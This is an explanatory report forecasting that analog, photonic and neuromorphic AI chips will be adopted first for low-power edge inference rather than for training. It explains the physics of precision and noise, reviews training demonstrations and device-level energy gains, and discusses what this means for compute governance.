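# Edge and Inference Niches as the Likely Entry Point for Unconventional AI Hardware

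## What is the forecast about unconventional AI chips, and what does it claim?

Nearly all of today's AI runs on digital processors, above all the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia sells to data centres. These chips represent every number as a string of bits, keep most of the numbers in separate memory, and move them back and forth to do arithmetic. "Unconventional AI hardware" refers to three families of chips that work differently. Analog in-memory chips multiply inside the memory itself, using electrical quantities such as current. Photonic processors do part of the arithmetic with light. Neuromorphic chips are based on ideas from the brain and usually compute only when a signal arrives. A few of these chips are on sale, but none has displaced the GPU, which still accounts for roughly 80% of revenue from AI accelerators.

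A common forecast is that unconventional AI chips will succeed first at running trained models in small, low-power devices, well before anyone uses them to train large models in data centres. Some writers on AI policy also worry that governments would find it harder to track AI that runs on this hardware.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic they share

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer has a grid of numbers called its weight matrix. The weights hold what the model has learned. Training sets the weights. A computer runs examples through the network, measures how wrong the output is, works out which way to nudge each weight, and repeats this a very large number of times. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed, as when a chatbot answers a question.

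Both depend on the same basic operation, the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix whose first row is 0.5 and −1 and whose second row is 2 and 0.25. If the inputs are 2 and 4, the first output is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 4 = −3 and the second is 2 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 5, which takes four MACs in total. The network then applies a simple nonlinear function. If that function turns negative numbers into zero, the next layer receives 0 and 5. A typical language model with 8 billion weights uses each weight about once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, so it needs about 8 billion MACs per token.

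Precision is the number of bits that represent each number. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values, while four bits can distinguish only 16. Training usually needs 16-bit formats for at least part of the work, but inference often works with 8 bits or fewer. Using 4 bits per weight instead of 16 shrinks an 8-billion-weight model from 16 gigabytes to 4.

Chip makers state speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and usually count a MAC as two operations. The usual measure of efficiency is TOPS per watt. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) lists Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, at 3,958 TOPS and 700 watts, or 5.65 TOPS per watt. Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2 reaches 15 TOPS per watt, at a little over 2 watts. IBM's analog research chip HERMES reaches 2.48 TOPS per watt in its high-precision mode and 9.76 in its low-precision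 mode, so whether it appears more efficient than the GPU depends on how precisely it reads out its results.

TOPS-per-watt figures are therefore hard to compare, because some cover a whole board with its memory and others only the chip. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (Xu, Banerjee and Gupta, 2025) recommends reporting the power of the full platform in energy comparisons. The measure also leaves out the time and energy needed to fetch the weights. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a phone that can read about 77 gigabytes per second from memory. If it runs an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits, it has to read all 4 gigabytes for each token, so it cannot exceed about 19 tokens per second however many TOPS its processor has. In representative figures for an older manufacturing process, one read from off-chip memory uses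 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an arithmetic operation on the chip uses a few. Much of the interest in unconventional hardware comes from this gap.

The gap matters most where power is scarce. An edge device, such as a sensor, phone, car, robot or laptop, processes data where it is produced. Patel and Singh estimate that a phone or laptop has a power budget of roughly 1 to 10 watts and a few gigabytes of memory that the model shares with everything else on the device. Data-centre inference means running models for many users on servers, where a single GPU may draw 700 watts.

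### The three families

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as a physical property of a memory cell, usually its electrical conductance. The input is applied as a voltage across the cell, and the current that flows is the voltage times the conductance, so Ohm's law does the multiplication. The currents from all the cells on a shared wire then add up on their own. Such an array could do all four MACs of the example above in one step, with extra cells to handle the negative weight. Data converters have to turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers. The other operations stay digital. On HERMES, the chip introduced in *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (2022), dedicated digital units carry out everything except the matrix-vector products. Digital circuits also have to correct the analog results, because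 cells and circuits never match perfectly. IBM researchers designed a unit for this in *A Precision-Optimized Fixed-Point Near-Memory Digital Processing Unit* (2024). If only part of a model fits the analog arrays, the digital part can use most of the energy.

A photonic processor encodes its inputs in light. In the most common design, the light passes through a mesh of interferometers, small circuits that split a beam and recombine it. Tiny heaters shift the phase of the light in each interferometer, and their voltage settings represent the weights. Interference then carries out the matrix multiplication as the light crosses the chip, using very little energy. But there is no practical way to store data in light, so the weights of a large language model still have to sit in electronic memory. The nonlinear step between layers usually happens in electronics too. According to Patel and Singh,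 the modulators, detectors and data converters that connect the optical and electronic parts consume most of the energy and chip area.

A neuromorphic chip sends brief signals called spikes between artificial neurons. Each neuron adds up the weighted spikes that reach it and fires when the total is high enough. The weights are stored in small memories beside the neurons, and a neuron that receives no spikes uses almost no energy. Most of the leading chips, including Loihi 2, are fully digital, but ordinary data still has to be translated into spikes and back, and conventional computers usually do the training. Xu and colleagues note that the energy advantage shrinks as spikes become more frequent, because the chip then spends more energy routing them.

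These labels are used loosely. Katti and colleagues count HERMES as neuromorphic because it combines memory and computation as the brain does. For this forecast, it belongs with the analog chips, since its main difficulties (noise, drift and data converters) come from analog physics and have little to do with spikes.

IBM's NorthPole causes more serious confusion because it is a digital chip that some sources class as analog or spiking. Its designers' paper, *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy et al., 2025), describes ordinary integer arithmetic at 8, 4 and 2 bits, plus 16-bit floating point, with all the weights in on-chip memory during inference. Yet *Memory Is All You Need* (2024), a survey of in-memory computing, presents it as an analog prototype with 35 million phase-change memory devices, details that belong to a separate IBM chip.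 The analyst Jon Peddie also classes it as analog in *Is a paradigm change needed to realize AGI?* *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) lists it among spiking chips, perhaps because it descends from TrueNorth, a spiking chip that IBM unveiled in 2014. IBM does build other chips for analog inference, and IBM Research describes the converters and digital blocks that one of them needs.

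Mistaking NorthPole for an analog chip credits analog computing with a good data-centre result that it has not achieved. A rack of 288 NorthPole cards draws 30 kilowatts and can run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter language model at once.

### What governments track today

Compute governance means influencing AI development by controlling or monitoring the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that officials can count, withhold and trace chips far more easily than data or algorithms. Governments mainly use export controls, which restrict the sale of high-performance AI chips to rival countries, and training thresholds, which single out models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took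 more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10^26. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares these rules with Britain's emerging code of practice and finds that none of them imposes obligations on inference.

This approach was developed around large clusters of advanced chips. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chips" only for high-end, data-centre-grade chips, and they recommend excluding small-scale computing from governance entirely, partly to protect people's privacy. They accept that some small-scale uses, such as specialised military AI, could be dangerous, but say these probably need other policies. That was a reasonable place to draw the line in 2024, but the forecast raises the question of what happens if a lot of capable AI runs on the small-scale hardware this approach leaves out.

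### Three claims in one forecast

The forecast claims that unconventional AI chips will be used for inference before training and in edge devices before data centres, and that the result will be harder to govern. These three claims rest on different evidence.

Hardware researchers broadly agree that unconventional AI chips will be used for inference before training. Katti and colleagues think the most promising near-term use of neuromorphic processors is real-time, low-power inference, with models that developers train elsewhere and then load onto the chip. Xu and colleagues reach a similar view of analog chips, which suit inference because the weights stay fixed and one calibration serves many runs. Training a broad range of models on analog chips remains an open problem, partly because of precision. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited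 Conductance States* that effective analog training requires at least 8 bits, while many promising memory devices offer only about 4. Nobody in this literature rules out training, though. Loihi 2 can already do some learning on the chip, and Li and colleagues propose getting around the precision limit by having several arrays correct one another's errors.

There is less agreement about whether unconventional chips will reach the edge before data centres, and forecasts differ by type of chip. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to reach the edge first. They think racks of these chips are unlikely to work alongside GPUs in the near term, because the field lacks the hardware, the software and the ability to process many users' requests in batches. Patel and Singh agree, and expect neuromorphic chips to run small models at the edge, but they expect photonics to prove useful first for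 moving data between chips inside data centres. Peddie divides the market in a similar way but gives photonic computing a larger role, saving energy alongside GPUs in data-centre inference.

Vendors' plans follow the same split. In 2021 Mythic, an analog chip company, announced a processor with 25 TOPS at 3 watts, and *Green Edge AI* (2023), a survey of low-energy AI, cites it as a candidate for edge devices. BrainChip aims its neuromorphic Akida design at wearables and other embedded products, while the photonics companies Q.ANT and Neurophos pitch their processors as partners for GPUs. These plans show where companies hope to sell, so they are fairly weak evidence of where the chips will succeed. The roadmap *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) predicts fast reasoning at the edge and large-scale training in the cloud, but it covers AI hardware in general, and the same split could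 occur with ordinary digital chips.

The forecast could be right that unconventional chips will be used for inference before training, but wrong that they will reach edge devices before data centres. This would happen if photonic processors ran trained models in data-centre servers but were never used for training.

Policy writers make two separate arguments for the claim about governance. Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal (2026), in *Governance at the Edge of Architecture*, argue that the rules use the wrong units. Regulators count floating-point operations, but neuromorphic chips work with sparse spikes and may keep changing their weights after deployment, so Kashif and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds do not apply to these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to monitor and control chips, leaves out neuromorphic and optical hardware, so the gap they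 point to is real. But their argument fits poorly with the claim that inference comes first. If developers train models on GPUs and only then move them to neuromorphic chips, the EU threshold still counts the training, whatever the model later runs on. The argument is strongest for chips that do much of their learning after deployment, which most forecasters expect to come later. Kashif and colleagues also cite NorthPole's efficiency as evidence, but NorthPole is a digital chip whose operations regulators can count.

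The other argument is about dispersion. Ansari warns that compression lets capabilities that once needed a cloud service run on consumer hardware, beyond the control of companies that regulators could otherwise hold responsible. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), models that need a lot of computation for each answer may keep users dependent on cloud providers, whom governments could require to check their customers, while more efficient models may move onto devices that their owners control.

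This version of the claim requires edge to come before data centres, but it doesn't require unconventional hardware. By 2026, flagship phones with ordinary digital processors supported models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and tracking those is already hard. Analog, photonic or neuromorphic chips could change how large a model fits within the same few watts.

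## Why is running a model easier for these chips than training one?

Inference consists mostly of multiplying by fixed matrices, and small errors in the results usually do little harm. Analog arrays do this well. Training needs the same multiplications, but it also requires calculating tiny corrections to the matrices accurately and writing them into the array repeatedly. Researchers have studied this difference most closely in analog in-memory chips, although photonic chips have some of the same problems.

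### How an analog array multiplies

The array, usually called a crossbar, is a grid of wires with a memory cell at every crossing. Inputs enter along the rows and outputs leave down the columns. The cells store the weights as conductances (how easily current flows through each cell). Conductance cannot be negative, so many chips use two cells for each weight and subtract one current from the other.

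Take the small layer from the previous section, with weights of 0.5 and −1 for the first output, 2 and 0.25 for the second, and inputs of 2 and 4. Suppose the chip represents a weight of 1 as 10 microsiemens, a unit of conductance, and an input of 1 as 0.05 volts. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. A data converter puts 0.1 volts on the first row and 0.2 volts on the second.
2. Ohm's law sets the current through each cell. In the first column, the cell for 0.5 (5 microsiemens) passes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 microamps. The cell for −1 (10 microsiemens) passes 2 microamps in the opposite direction.
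3. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that meet on a wire add up. The first column carries 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 microamps and the second carries 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.
4. Another converter reads the columns. An output of 1 corresponds to 0.5 microamps, so the answers are −3 and 5, as they should be.

Real arrays are much larger. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM design with 512 rows and 512 columns, which performs 262,144 multiplications at once. Its inputs all have the same voltage, and larger inputs last longer. A circuit at the foot of each column turns the current into pulses and counts them.

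### Where the errors come from

Every step of this process is slightly inaccurate. First, the programming circuit does not set cells to exactly the intended conductance, and no two cells respond to a programming pulse in quite the same way. If the cell that should hold 20 microsiemens ends up at 21, the second output in the example becomes 5.2 instead of 5.

Conductance also drifts after programming. This is a particular problem in phase-change memory, which stores a weight by switching a small spot of material between a glassy and a crystalline state. The usual model is a power law, in which conductance after *t* seconds is its value at one second multiplied by *t*<sup>−ν</sup>. If ν is 0.05, a cell keeps only about 57% of its one-second conductance after a day. The chip can easily correct most of this by multiplying all the outputs by one number, because the cells drift at similar rates.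 The error from differences in drift between cells remains.

The current also fluctuates randomly, even when nothing else changes, because heat moves the electrons in any resistor and memory cells add fluctuations of their own. Voltage drops along the wires when a lot of current flows, which Luquin and colleagues find is the most significant circuit error in their design. This error is not random, but it is hard to correct because it depends on all the inputs at once. Finally, the converter rounds every output to the nearest level it can represent and cuts off anything outside its range.

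Rounding can remove errors as well as introduce them. A 4-bit converter with levels one unit apart would round the faulty 5.2 to 5, removing the error, while an 8-bit converter covering the same range would output something close to 5.2. The extra bits are useful only if the analog signal is accurate enough to justify them, and that accuracy is hard to achieve.

### What an extra bit costs

Each extra bit of precision halves the spacing between signal levels, so the random noise must also fall by half. Averaging four independent readings does this, so an extra bit takes about four times the signal energy when noise limits the circuit.

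The same rule follows from the physics of a capacitor, which many analog circuits use to collect the signal. Heat makes its voltage fluctuate, with a mean-square value of *kT/C*, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *C* the capacitance. If the signal has a range of *V* volts and the circuit has to resolve *B* bits, the levels are *V*/2<sup>*B*</sup> apart. Rounding to the nearest level already causes a mean-square error of one-twelfth of that spacing squared. Setting the thermal noise equal to the rounding error gives a minimum signal energy of

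*E* = *CV*<sup>2</sup> = 12*kT* × 4<sup>*B*</sup>.

At room temperature, this comes to about 0.013 femtojoules (millionths of a billionth of a joule) for a 4-bit reading. An 8-bit reading needs 4<sup>4</sup>, or 256, times as much energy, about 3.3 femtojoules. A 16-bit reading needs about 210 picojoules, 65,536 times the 8-bit figure.

Extra precision takes far less additional energy in digital circuits than in analog ones. The work in a digital multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so going from 4 to 8 bits, or from 8 to 16, takes about four times as much. In an analog chip, a column of 512 cells spreads the energy of each reading over 512 multiplications, so the theoretical minimum energy per multiplication is tiny at 8 bits. At 16 bits it is about 0.4 picojoules, which is already close to what digital arithmetic uses, and real analog circuits need many times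 the minimum.

The fourfold rule is a limit and does not describe every circuit. At low precision, other parts of a converter often use more energy than the noise requires, and each extra bit comes closer to doubling the energy. Pulse length in the IBM design also roughly doubles with each bit. A 4-bit input pulse lasts up to 15 nanoseconds and a 7-bit pulse up to 127, so an 8-bit pulse would last up to 255. Going from 4 to 8 bits in a real chip probably takes between 16 and 256 times as much signal energy.

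Designers can also split a number into pieces. Luquin and colleagues test a scheme that sends the top four bits of an input in 15 nanoseconds and the bottom three in 7, for a total of 22 nanoseconds instead of 127. Other designs store the high and low bits of a weight in separate cells. Splitting makes precision easier to achieve, but it takes extra readings or extra cells, and the chip has to read the high bits very accurately because errors there matter more.

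All of this favours low-precision inference.

### How inference copes with the errors

Even at low precision, an ordinary model usually fails if a developer simply copies it onto an analog array. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports simulations in which, one day after programming, the stored weights had an effective precision of only about 4 bits. With 6-bit output converters and resistive memory, the image classifier ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photo recognition. Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion parameters, fell from 74.4% to 27.0% on average across four mostly multiple-choice tests (MMLU, HellaSwag and two versions of ARC), where guessing would score about 25%.

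The established remedy is hardware-aware training. Developers train or fine-tune the model on conventional computers while adding simulated analog errors to its calculations, so that its weights still work when the errors are present. This works well, but it needs training data and a lot of computing. Karfakis and Gupta point to the "analog foundation models" that Julian Büchel and colleagues adapted in 2025, which took billions of tokens of training. The results also depend on which errors the developers simulate. When Luquin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and ALBERT, two older language models, with simple random noise, the models became resistant to noisy cells and converter rounding but much less resistant to voltage drop.

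Karfakis and Gupta's method avoids retraining. It transforms the numbers before storing them, which makes the errors smaller without changing the correct answer. Suppose two outputs are 8 and 0. The converter's range has to reach 8, so its levels are coarse. If the array instead computes the sum and difference of the two outputs, each divided by the square root of 2, both are about 5.7. The converter can then use a narrower range with finer levels, and a digital circuit recovers the 8 and the 0 afterwards. A similar mixing of the weights prevents a few large ones from squeezing the rest into a small part of the cells' range. The method also subtracts the average input beforehand and adds back its effect digitally, so the noisy array doesn't have to compute the part of the answer that is always the same.

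With these changes, ViT-B/16 recovered to 82.9% and Phi-4 to 72.2%, both within 2.2 percentage points of the original models. All the image models tested came within 4.2 points of the originals with 6-bit or 8-bit converters. Using 4-bit converters lowered their scores by a further 2.3 points on average. The image models lost at most 1.7 points over five days without reprogramming. The extra digital work made up less than 1% of the model's operations.

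The method also comes close to hardware-aware training in settings that copy earlier published tests:

| Model | Copied without changes | Hardware-aware training | Karfakis and Gupta, no retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images), phase-change memory | 61.3% | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| ResNet-50 (images), resistive memory | 58.1% | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| ResNet-18 (images), phase-change memory | 56.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% |
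| ResNet-18 (images), resistive memory | 44.9% | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Phi-3-mini (language) | 72.9% | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (language) | 36.4% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

These results come from simulations, so a real chip could have errors that the simulator leaves out. The method also works better on larger language models, which is a drawback for edge devices. Phi-4 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B came within 4 points of their original accuracy with 6- and 8-bit converters, but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B still had larger gaps, and models of that size fit most easily on a phone.

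### What training adds

Hardware-aware training and Karfakis and Gupta's method both rely on the weights being finished, which lets developers fit the corrections to the model and leave them unchanged. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making Analog Training Scale* that this doesn't carry over to training, where the weights and signals keep changing and an error in one step affects every later step.

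Training repeats three calculations for every layer. The forward pass multiplies the inputs by the weight matrix. The backward pass multiplies an error signal by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, which a crossbar can do if the chip drives the columns and reads the rows. The third calculation multiplies every error by every input to get the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment to each weight. Analog hardware handles the first two fairly well. Most of the difficulty comes from the third and from writing its results into the cells.

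Gradients need more precision than any other numbers used in training. Wu and colleagues showed this on a digital computer by training a small language model on Shakespeare's text and cutting the precision of one kind of number at a time from 16 to 8 bits. Reducing the precision of the weights or the activations (the values that pass between layers) made almost no difference to the result, but reducing the precision of the gradients ruined it.

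Training is harder because the contributions of different training examples to a weight update mostly cancel out. Wu and colleagues give the example of one contribution of +10.0 and another of −9.9, which add up to 0.1. If the hardware can only represent even numbers, these become +10 and −10, which add up to zero. In inference, a rounding error of 0.1 would be 1% of the signal, but here it erases the whole update from the two examples.

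Even an accurate update may be too small to write. A 4-bit cell has 16 levels, so if its weight ranges from −1 to 1, the levels are about 0.13 apart. An update of 0.001 is less than a hundredth of that. With 8 bits the levels are about 0.008 apart, which is still too coarse for most small updates, but far fewer of them have to be accumulated before they add up to one level. This fits Li and colleagues' 8-bit threshold for analog training.

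Cells also respond unevenly. A chip changes a weight by sending the cell short electrical pulses, and in many devices a pulse that raises the conductance changes it by a different amount than one that lowers it. If each upward pulse adds 1 unit and each downward pulse removes 1.5, ten of each leave the cell 5 units too low instead of cancelling out. The step sizes also depend on the cell's current state, so a long series of mixed pulses tends to pull the weight towards the value where the upward and downward steps are equal, regardless of what the model needs. A circuit could check and correct each write, but Wu and colleagues note that the repeated reading and correcting takes extra time and energy.

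Writing also wears out memory cells. Flash memory, which some analog chips use, typically lasts about 10,000 to 100,000 write cycles. An inference chip reprogrammed every day for ten years would write each cell about 3,650 times, while a single training run of 100,000 steps that changed every weight at every step could wear out the cells. This comparison exaggerates the problem for some devices, because other kinds of memory last longer and a small pulse stresses a cell less than a full rewrite. Still, Wu and colleagues report that concern about endurance led an earlier team to calculate gradients digitally instead of applying them directly in the array.

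Training also needs a lot of extra ordinary memory, which an analog array does not reduce. The gradient calculation uses each layer's inputs, so the computer has to save them from the forward pass until the backward pass reaches that layer. For a model with 32 layers that each pass along 4,096 numbers per token, saving one set of 16-bit values for a single passage of 2,048 tokens takes about half a gigabyte, and training processes many passages at once. Xu and colleagues also list the records kept by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, among the memory burdens of training. The popular optimizer Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. At 32 bits, these take 64 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, 16 times what the same model needs for inference at 4 bits.

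The last difficulty is calibration, because the size of the signals changes as the model learns. A range that was right at the start of training may later cut off large values or round small ones to zero. To keep the inputs in range, Wu and colleagues rescale each set by its largest value, which works for any distribution but adds a digital step every time.

One way to handle the gradients is to split the work between analog and digital hardware. Analog arrays do the forward and backward multiplications, while digital circuits calculate the gradients, run the optimizer and keep a running total of each weight's pending updates. When a weight's total exceeds one conductance step, the chip sends a pulse to that weight's memory cell. This avoids losing small updates and greatly reduces the number of writes. But for every 512-by-512 array, the digital side has to store 262,144 running totals and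 calculate as many gradient values for each training example, whereas an array that updated itself directly would need only the 512 inputs and 512 errors. The method therefore brings back some of the data movement that in-memory computing is meant to remove.

### Training demonstrations and their size

Several groups have nevertheless trained networks with unconventional hardware, in work ranging from complete training on a small chip to simulations of much larger systems.

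Photonic researchers have gone furthest in keeping the whole training process on the chip, with very small networks. In *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*, Pai, Sun and colleagues trained a three-layer network to classify data. They sent light through the chip in both directions and measured the optical power inside it to calculate the gradients. Each layer had four ports, so the whole network had only a few dozen adjustable values. The nonlinear functions between layers still ran on a digital computer. Laser Focus World's *Photonic neural network chip makes calculations a breeze* describes the training as a proof of concept, partly because the heaters that set the weights are slow, use a lot of energy and disturb one another.

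In 2026, Farshid Ashtiani, Mohamad Hossein Idjadi and Kwangwoong Kim of Nokia Bell Labs published a more complete version in *Nature*. Their chip has separate optical paths for the forward and backward passes and finds the gradients by making light from the two paths interfere. According to a blog summary, *Integrated Photonic Neural Network with On-Chip Backpropagation Training*, the chip reached over 90% accuracy on two classification tasks and matched an ideal digital version of the same network. It also kept learning steadily despite manufacturing flaws, because it measures the gradients on the same imperfect hardware that will later run the model. This is an advantage of training on the chip, since a model trained elsewhere needs some other way to correct for those flaws. Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026) reports that a team at Xidian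 University in China has used a pair of photonic chips for reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. All of these networks are far smaller than even a modest language model, which has billions of weights.

The AX100, a Chinese analog chip from Anatrix, helps with one step of training by solving matrix equations. Most training follows the slope of the error downhill. Second-order methods also use the curvature, which often lets them reach a good result in fewer steps, but they need the inverse of a large matrix or an equivalent calculation. *Scalable Thermodynamic Second-order Optimization* (2025) explains that for a widely studied method of this kind, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the matrix's size, so doubling the size takes eight times as much work.

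An analog circuit can solve a matrix equation in one step if the crossbar sits inside a feedback loop with amplifiers, an approach that *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (2026) reviews. To solve 2*x* = 6, for instance, the circuit feeds in a current of 6 units, and the amplifier adjusts the voltage on a cell with a conductance of 2 until the two currents balance, which happens when the voltage is 3. With a full matrix, all the unknown voltages settle together. In *First Demonstration of Second-order Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) used resistive memory in this way to run a second-order optimizer. The weakness of such circuits has been precision. The same group, led by Zhong Sun at Peking University, announced an improvement in precision in October 2025. In Peking University's *China’s analogue AI chip could work 1,000 times faster than Nvidia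 GPU* (2025), the researchers call precision the "central bottleneck" of analog computing.

AX100 turns that research into a product. According to company figures published in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (张, 2026, *矩阵方程求解速度快千倍 国产新型模拟计算芯片问世*), the chip solves an equation in under 100 nanoseconds and uses about 80 milliwatts. In training tests, the second-order method cut update overhead by 92% for an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct data) with 2.93 million parameters, and by 56% for a Transformer with 2.72 million. The Transformer result is more relevant because today's language models use that design, but a language model with 8 billion parameters is almost 3,000 times larger than the Transformer tested.

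The percentages also cover only the parameter updates, not the forward and backward passes. If updates made up a tenth of a training run, a 92% cut would save about 9% overall. Neither 张 nor Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) names the method the company used as its baseline, so some of the saving may come from the second-order method and some from the chip. Even so, AX100 is a partial exception to the idea that these chips will start with inference, because its maker tested the analog chip on training at an early stage. The design avoids the hardest problem by leaving the model's weights in digital memory and only solving equations.

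*Physical Muon* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour, with an analog circuit performing one step of Muon, a newer optimizer. A small network trained with a simulated version of the circuit learned a four-class task perfectly. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the circuit is projected to use 0.45 to 1.04 joules per update for that step, compared with 1.38 to 3.00 joules for a digital version.

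Wu and colleagues' simulations are the largest test of training with the weights in analog cells. They trained language models from scratch on web text at five sizes, from 6.8 million to 123.6 million parameters. Most earlier studies used models with at most a few million parameters, and those with tens of millions either fine-tuned an existing model or assumed that the chip could set its weights precisely. Wu and colleagues based the simulated cells on measurements of electrochemical memory, which changes its conductance by moving ions, and included uneven steps and converter errors in the simulation.

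The analog models were worse than digital ones at every size, but they improved with size at nearly the same rate. Doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, by about 14.8% for the analog models and 15.2% for the digital ones. In a separate comparison, an earlier analog method failed to learn at all, while the new method reached a loss of 4.87 at the largest size, against 4.55 for digital training. This is fairly good evidence that analog errors do not make training impossible at larger scales, but the study trained each size only once, and an 8-billion-parameter model is about 65 times larger than its biggest model.

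The simulation gives little evidence about whether analog training would save energy. The simulated chip used 16-bit converters for inputs and 9-bit converters for outputs, and Wu and colleagues did not model the power, area or time these would need. Under the fourfold rule, a 9-bit reading takes about 1,000 times the signal energy of a 4-bit one, so converters this precise could use up much of the energy that analog multiplication saves.

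## Why might low-power devices adopt these chips first, and how much of the advantage survives in a whole device?

Analog arrays suit inference, but data centres run trained models too. The forecast that small devices will adopt these arrays first therefore depends on features of those devices, such as tight power limits and tasks that rarely change. Several of these features favour any efficient chip, including digital ones. Most of the figures that make analog chips look attractive describe a single array, and much of the advantage disappears in a complete device.

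### What small devices offer these chips

The strongest reason is that low-power devices have a limited power supply, while a data centre can buy more. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one extra watt costs a data centre about 88 cents a year before cooling, so operators can trade efficiency against speed, price and the trouble of changing suppliers. A smartwatch battery holds roughly one watt-hour, so a processor drawing one watt would empty it in about an hour, while one drawing 10 milliwatts would run for about four days. Heat also matters because a sealed case with no fan can only lose heat through its surface. As Peddie (2026) points out in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, computing takes a large share of a robot's power budget, so a more efficient chip also allows a smaller battery, less cooling and less weight.

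Small devices also run small models, which can fit inside the arrays. *MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip that joins a phase-change memory array to digital processors and stores 1.52 million 4-bit weights per square millimetre. At that density, a small version of the image classifier MobileNetV3, with 2.5 million weights, would need less than 2 square millimetres, and ResNet-50, with 25.6 million, would need about 17. A language model with 8 billion weights would need about 5,300, roughly six times the area of the largest chip that standard equipment can print in one piece. Phase-change memory also keeps its contents without power, so a sensor could switch off between uses and restart without reloading its model.

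Some devices cannot wait for a distant server, or cannot reach one. In *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0*, Baltieri and Peruzzi (2026) note that self-driving cars, factory automation and medical imaging need answers in under 10 milliseconds, which a round trip to the cloud cannot deliver. In *Cloud to Edge*, Renney, Trad and colleagues (2026) add drones and industrial or military sites, where the connection may fail or the data may have to stay on a controlled network. These are good reasons to compute locally, but not to choose analog chips over digital ones. The digital Hailo-8 chip ran ResNet-50 in about 5 milliseconds in Baltieri and Peruzzi's tests.

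Fixed tasks are a stronger reason to use analog chips in particular. A security camera that runs one detector on 30 frames a second for five years uses the same weights about 4.7 billion times, so even an hour spent calibrating the chip adds less than a microsecond per use. A server that switches between models would have to repeat some of the calibration at each switch. However, every analog chip has its own errors, so a company that sells a million sensors may have to measure and correct each chip, and that cost is harder to absorb in a cheap sensor than in an expensive server card.

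The fifth reason is software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it hard to sell them a different chip for general use, but a company making a doorbell needs only one model to work. Baltieri and Peruzzi found that even this is often difficult when they tried 12 fairly ordinary image models on each chip. An Nvidia GPU ran all 12, but Hailo-8 and EdgeCortix's Sakura II each failed on four, and Axelera's Metis on six. They could not test a chip from SiMa.ai at all, because its software accepted data only through a media-streaming pipeline. All of these chips are digital, and an analog chip needs the same kind of software plus tools to handle its errors. Nvidia also has a software advantage in some edge markets. Dotson (2026) reports in *Physical AI custom chip startup SiMa.ai raises $150M at $1.45B valuation* that CUDA-based software dominates robotics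 and other "physical AI".

Finally, analog chips may not need the most advanced factories. MEGATRON uses a 28-nanometre process, and Global Times reports that Anatrix can make its AX100 on mature production lines. *A 33.6-136.2 TOPS/W Nonlinear Analog Computing-In-Memory Macro for Multi-bit LSTM Accelerator* (2025) reports the efficiency in its title for an analog array on a 65-nanometre process, which dates from the mid-2000s. Older processes are cheaper to design for, which helps a start-up selling into many small markets.

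In The Amp Hour's *Subthreshold Innovation at Ambiq with Scott Hanson* (2026), Hanson recalls that Ambiq, the very low-power digital chip company he founded, planned to save money by staying behind the latest processes, then realised it had to keep pace with them to compete. The array itself may work well on an old process, but the digital circuits around it would be larger and less efficient than a competitor's.

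### From one array to a whole device

The effect of a better array on a whole device depends on how much energy the array's work used in the first place. Suppose a digital device uses 1 unit of energy in total and matrix multiplication accounts for a share *s*. If an analog array cuts that part *k*-fold, the device now uses (1 − *s*) for everything else and *s*/*k* for the multiplication. Its overall efficiency improves by a factor of

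gain = 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

With *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 20, the new total is 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525, so the gain is about 1.9. With *s* = 0.95, the total is 0.05 + 0.0475 = 0.0975 and the gain is about 10.3.

| Share of energy in matrix multiplication | Array 5 times better | Array 20 times better | Array 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 |

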